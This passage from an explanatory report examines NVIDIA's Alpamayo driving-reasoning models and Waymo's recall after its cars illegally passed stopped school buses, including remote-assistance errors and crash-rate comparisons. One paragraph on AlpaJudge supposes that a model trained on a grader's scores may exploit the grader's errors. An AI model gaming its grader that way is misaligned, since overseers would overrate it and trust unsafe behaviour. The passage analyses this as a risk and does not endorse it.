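The larger gain on hard scenes gives this argument only moderate support. The scenes are rare cases from NVIDIA's own driving data. They were collected in different areas from the training data but may still resemble situations in it. A stronger test would use kinds of events that the developers deliberately left out of the training data. If the explanation doesn't affect the path, the model also can't reason through a strange scene in words and then act on the conclusion.

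### Delay, invented objects and model graders

On a powerful workstation graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce an explanation and a path, while the path-only version took 29. The additional 70 milliseconds went on generating about 40 tokens (words or parts of words) of explanation. A car at 30 mph travels another 0.9 metres in that time, and would travel further during a longer explanation. This short delay is worthwhile only if the explanation improves the plan.

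Invented objects are harder to deal with. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that supervised training doesn't guarantee that the text matches the image. The grader can mark down an explanation that mentions a pedestrian who doesn't exist, but it receives images only from the last moment before the decision, so it may miss something that was visible a second earlier. It also compares the text with a reference explanation that another model may have written. If GPT-5 wrote the reference and overlooked a cyclist, an explanation that correctly mentions the cyclist could lose points.

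The researchers were more careful about relying on a language model's judgment when they checked their dataset. They warned that language models make mistakes when judging chains of cause and effect, so they gave GPT-5 a series of true-or-false questions, and its answers agreed with people's 92% of the time. That figure doesn't apply to the grader used in reinforcement learning, which gives a single score from 0 to 5. If the grader is Cosmos-Reason, it may also share blind spots with the driving model built from it.

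NVIDIA has since released AlpaJudge, a grader calibrated against human judgements. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes using it to evaluate explanations, choose training examples and supply rewards. Calibration should make its scores more meaningful, but a model trained to maximise them may learn to exploit the grader's remaining errors. AlpaJudge would then overrate that model.

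### Later releases and use in cars

NVIDIA renamed Alpamayo-R1 to Alpamayo 1 in January 2026 and released a version with 10 billion parameters. NVIDIA's page for the next model, *Alpamayo 1.5 10B*, lists the first paper's results as the benchmark score, followed by "TODO", so those results are not evidence that the newer model drives better.

NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super on 4 August 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use, according to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*. The model has 32 billion parameters and takes in views from all around the car, according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*. It came with a tool that writes explanations for driving data without human labellers, which makes the explanations cheaper to produce but removes a check on their accuracy.

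The newer models can also train in closed loop using AlpaGym, a reinforcement learning framework built on the AlpaSim simulator. The reinforcement learning in the original paper instead scored paths proposed for recorded scenes. NVIDIA reports that closed-loop training improved the closed-loop performance of Alpamayo 2 Edge, released in November 2026, by 48.9% over the best version trained without it. That figure measures driving performance, not whether the explanations govern the path.

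Alpamayo 2 Edge has 2 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a car's own computer. It takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a path on NVIDIA's in-car hardware, and it writes explanations only in situations it classifies as needing them. This saves time in routine traffic, but if the model misclassifies an unusual scene as routine, it will write no explanation in the kind of case explanations are meant for.

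NVIDIA originally intended carmakers to use the Alpamayo models as teacher models for training smaller ones for their vehicles. It named Jaguar Land Rover, Lucid and Uber as companies that could use them to speed up work on Level 4 driving. In the original project, a test car running Alpamayo-R1 drove through city traffic without human intervention. This shows that the model can control a real car but provides little evidence about its crash rate. Public sources don't make clear which production cars, if any, use an Alpamayo model or a smaller one trained from it.

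## Waymo and stopped school buses

A company's diagnosis of a failure can also be incomplete. In autumn 2025 Waymo concluded that one software release had caused its cars to repeatedly pass stopped school buses illegally, and by 17 November it had installed a fix in every affected car. A year later NHTSA reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after that date.

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign while children get on or off. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for them on a two-lane road without a median, and the rules for wider roads vary (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

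### From a video in Atlanta to a recall

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a school bus that was letting students off. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to the students, and along the bus's whole left side, past the extended stop arm. A local station, WXIA-TV, aired video that month of a Waymo car driving round a school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only the Atlanta incident. But Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

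School districts had been keeping their own counts. The Austin Independent School District in Texas, which has cameras on its buses, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in the first months of the school year. In one case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reported that Atlanta's public schools counted six cases between May and 11 November.

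Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December. Its software has features that keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. According to Waymo, these features did not cause cars to pass stopped school buses until a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Afterwards, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

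Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company installed corrected software between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises keeping out of the way over waiting for the bus. It also included other changes to behaviour around school buses, which the recall report doesn't describe. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions.

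Those 12 citations cover only about half of the 25 passes the two districts had recorded by then. Some of the other passes may not have led to a citation. But Atlanta's count began in May, before the August release, so that release can't explain all the passes.

### Incidents after the fix

On 20 November the Austin school district's general counsel wrote to Waymo that its cars had passed stopped school buses five more times since the company's 5 November letter. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo disagreed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. These five passes are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it for most of that period.

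Later incidents are stronger evidence. Austin had counted 20 citations by 1 December. On 19 December, Blad writes, a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus. School Transportation News reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, and Atlanta had counted nine by the end of January. The NTSB is also examining a pass in Austin on 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

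Waymo maintained that its updates had "meaningfully improved" its cars' behaviour around school buses. It also said that it had met the Austin district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", according to Lung and Carlson, in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall's remedy worked, and can lead the agency to demand another recall. The agency said it did so because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

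The two districts have made public about 25 incidents from before the fix and roughly nine from after it, so their figures do not show a majority after the fix. NHTSA presumably has reports from Waymo that outsiders haven't seen. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the agency kept both the total number of incidents and the number reported by the manufacturer confidential.

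Even if a clear majority of the incidents came after the fix, the fix could still have reduced their rate, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 10 buses in the two months before the fix and 15 in the nine school months after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, although the monthly rate fell by two-thirds. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period. In December 2025, it asked Waymo for the number of such encounters.

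Waymo's statement about citations has a similar weakness. A car can pass a bus without getting a citation, for example if the bus has no camera, and schools are closed for much of the summer. The statement is consistent with the public record, in which the last known pass was on 25 March, but it doesn't rule out later ones.

### A remote worker's answer

The best-documented incident after the fix happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. The weather was clear, and the bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of a road with two through lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no median. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out.

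A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice but does not drive it. After a fourth car, travelling in the Waymo car's direction, had passed the bus, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo car, and none hit anyone.

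The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No" or describe the images on the assistant's screen. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that the passing traffic prompted the car's question, but the NTSB's account gives only the order of events. The NTSB is also looking at an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

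A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote assistants, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo's assistant answered a direct question incorrectly, which is a different failure of human backup from the Tempe crash, where Uber's operator wasn't watching the road.

### What Waymo has published about its training

Waymo's research papers describe methods it has tried, including training ChauffeurNet to imitate expert drivers and adding a safety reward in the 2022 experiment. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo described in general terms the system in its cars, which combines teacher and student models, an automated critic, reinforcement learning in simulation and a separate check on each path. Waymo has not disclosed how many stopped school buses its training data contains.

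Each of these parts could teach or permit the wrong behaviour at a school bus. The reward in the 2022 experiment penalised only getting too close to vehicles or the edge of the road, so a car that passed a stop arm with more than a metre to spare would receive no penalty. Waymo's current rewards are presumably more detailed, but they would need a term for the law on stopped school buses. Passing a stopped bus hardly ever ends in a crash, so a penalty for crashes would do little to discourage it. The critic would also need a criterion for this law, and a student would copy any teacher that sets off too early.

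The separate check can reject a path past a school bus only if it has the right information about the bus's lights and stop arm. On 12 January the assistant may have given the check the wrong information by answering "No", though Waymo hasn't explained how the software uses such answers.

### Testing four explanations

One possible explanation is that Waymo's training data had too few examples of stopped school buses. They are not rare for the fleet as a whole. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January 2026 that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters every week. Particular views of a bus may still be rare, such as the one from the side street in Atlanta. Waymo's work with the Austin schools on light patterns suggests that it wanted more recordings of the signals, but it may have wanted them for testing instead of training. The fix for the August fault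 apparently did not rely mainly on more examples, because Waymo describes it as a change in what the car prioritizes. Outsiders can't test this explanation further without knowing the composition of the training data.

**The software may have misread the bus's signals.** The strongest evidence for this is the question on 12 January, because the software had low confidence either that the vehicle was a school bus or that its signals were on. Flashing lights are hard for cameras to detect, since a single image may capture a lamp while it is dark. This explanation fits the recalled fault less well, because in those incidents the cars were stopping or had already stopped for the bus, so the software had probably detected that they needed to stop. The Atlanta incident could support either view, because the car stopped first but was on a side street and may have stopped for the junction.

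Waymo's recall report supports the explanation that the cars made a wrong choice after stopping, for the incidents it covers, and it identifies the mechanism and the software release. The wrong choice began with a wrong prediction about another vehicle, as in Waymo's earlier recall over the towed pickup. However, the account comes only from Waymo, and the form's "Description of the cause" section is blank. The report doesn't make clear whether the features for priority vehicles are hand-written or learned. It is also unclear whether the car that crossed the opposing lane on 19 December had a form of the same fault that the fix missed, or a different fault.

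**Human assistance.** The human assistant's answer on 12 January came immediately before the car moved off, so it very probably contributed to that violation. But it doesn't fully explain the violation. The car requested help only because its software was uncertain, and its design let one mistaken answer release it while the stop arms were out. The published accounts of the other incidents don't show whether an assistant was involved.

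NHTSA has asked Waymo for much of the missing evidence. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requests Waymo's criteria for letting a car or a remote assistant decide to pass a stopped bus. For each incident, it also requests video of any remote assistance and the paths that the software planned for the car and predicted for others. Like the timelines that the agency requested from Tesla, these records could help distinguish a misread signal from a wrong choice. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public, and none of the letter's twelve requests mentions training data.

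### Checking a repair

The August release shows why engineers have to look for new faults as well as the one they set out to fix. Waymo changed its predictions, presumably to improve them, and a feature that had worked until then began to send cars past stopped school buses. Retraining a network carries the same risk, because the same parameters affect many behaviours.

To check whether a repair has fixed the target fault, engineers can rerun the recorded incidents in closed-loop simulation and vary details such as the angle of approach, the pattern of the lights, the number of lanes and whether other cars drive past the bus. After 12 January they would also need to include wrong answers from an assistant. If the repair works only in the recorded incidents, it may not have fixed the general behaviour.

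Results from the road take longer to become informative. Waymo's 12 linked citations came over 51 days, an average of about 3.3 per fortnight. If such events happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in a fortnight is

$$P(\text{none})=e^{-m}$$

where $m$ is the number expected in that time.

| Effect of the fix | Expected citations in two weeks, $m$ | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
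| No effect | 3.3 | 4% |
| Prevents 80% | 0.66 | 52% |
| Prevents 95% | 0.16 | 85% |
| Prevents all | 0 | 100% |

Two weeks without an incident would therefore be good evidence that a fix had some effect, but poor evidence that it had removed the fault. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, 15 days after the installation finished, and schools were on holiday for part of that time. The company had already called its fixes sufficient when it announced the recall, and it declined to suspend service around the school run, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

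Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep its cars driving while their software is known to break road rules. He notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. Pausing driving or adding safety drivers would have protected children while Waymo collected evidence that the fix worked, though supervised cars might have produced fewer clear violations to learn from.

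A repair can also make a car too cautious. Software that refused to move whenever it was unsure about a bus would pass every test of the fault being fixed, but on the road it might wait behind an empty school bus parked for the day or block a fire engine, which the priority-vehicle features were meant to prevent. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze at unlit traffic lights and blocked other vehicles. Tests of a school bus fix therefore need to include parked school buses, public buses pulling out and emergency vehicles approaching from behind.

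Waymo's repair for freeway construction zones followed a similar course. In a June recall report to NHTSA (2026), Waymo said its cars had driven into closed lanes because the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. That wording leaves open whether perception or the choice of path was to blame. Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. The incidents that led California to bar Waymo's cars from freeways happened in November, less than five months later.

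Waymo then stopped freeway service in every state. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The first covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy the next day. The second covers junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November, the day NHTSA opened the school bus query.

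### Crash rates and the collision in Santa Monica

Waymo's overall crash record looks much better than its record with school buses. In December 2025, Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) gives a newer company figure of 95% for serious injuries, but this needs confirmation because the page misreports what the remote assistant was asked.

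The method compares crashes by driverless cars with what Waymo calls statistically comparable human benchmarks. Comparing drivers within the same cities is fairer than using a national average, which includes rural roads and long motorway journeys. But the human crash rate is an estimate that depends on how completely people report crashes and whether the benchmark matches the streets and hours in which Waymo drives. These problems matter more for minor crashes than for serious injuries, which are more likely to be reported.

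Outside analyses broadly support the claim. NPR cites two, by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, which agree that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew.

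There is much less evidence about deaths. Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel, according to TechRadar's *Waymo pulls driverless taxis from all US highways*. American drivers average a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so about three would be expected over that distance, which is too few for a precise comparison.

Peña has said he is confident that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. Crash rates can't settle this, because they leave out cars that pass a stop arm without hitting anyone. One survey-based estimate is that drivers illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. But comparing the yearly total with Waymo's record would require dividing each by the number of stopped buses encountered, and Waymo does not appear to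 have published that number for its cars.

On 23 January 2026, during the school bus investigations, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the car in front, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her. She reported minor injuries.

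Waymo says that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before the impact. Using a model it describes as peer-reviewed, the company estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with the human driver. The comparison assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a queue of parents at drop-off time, and NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at those hours.
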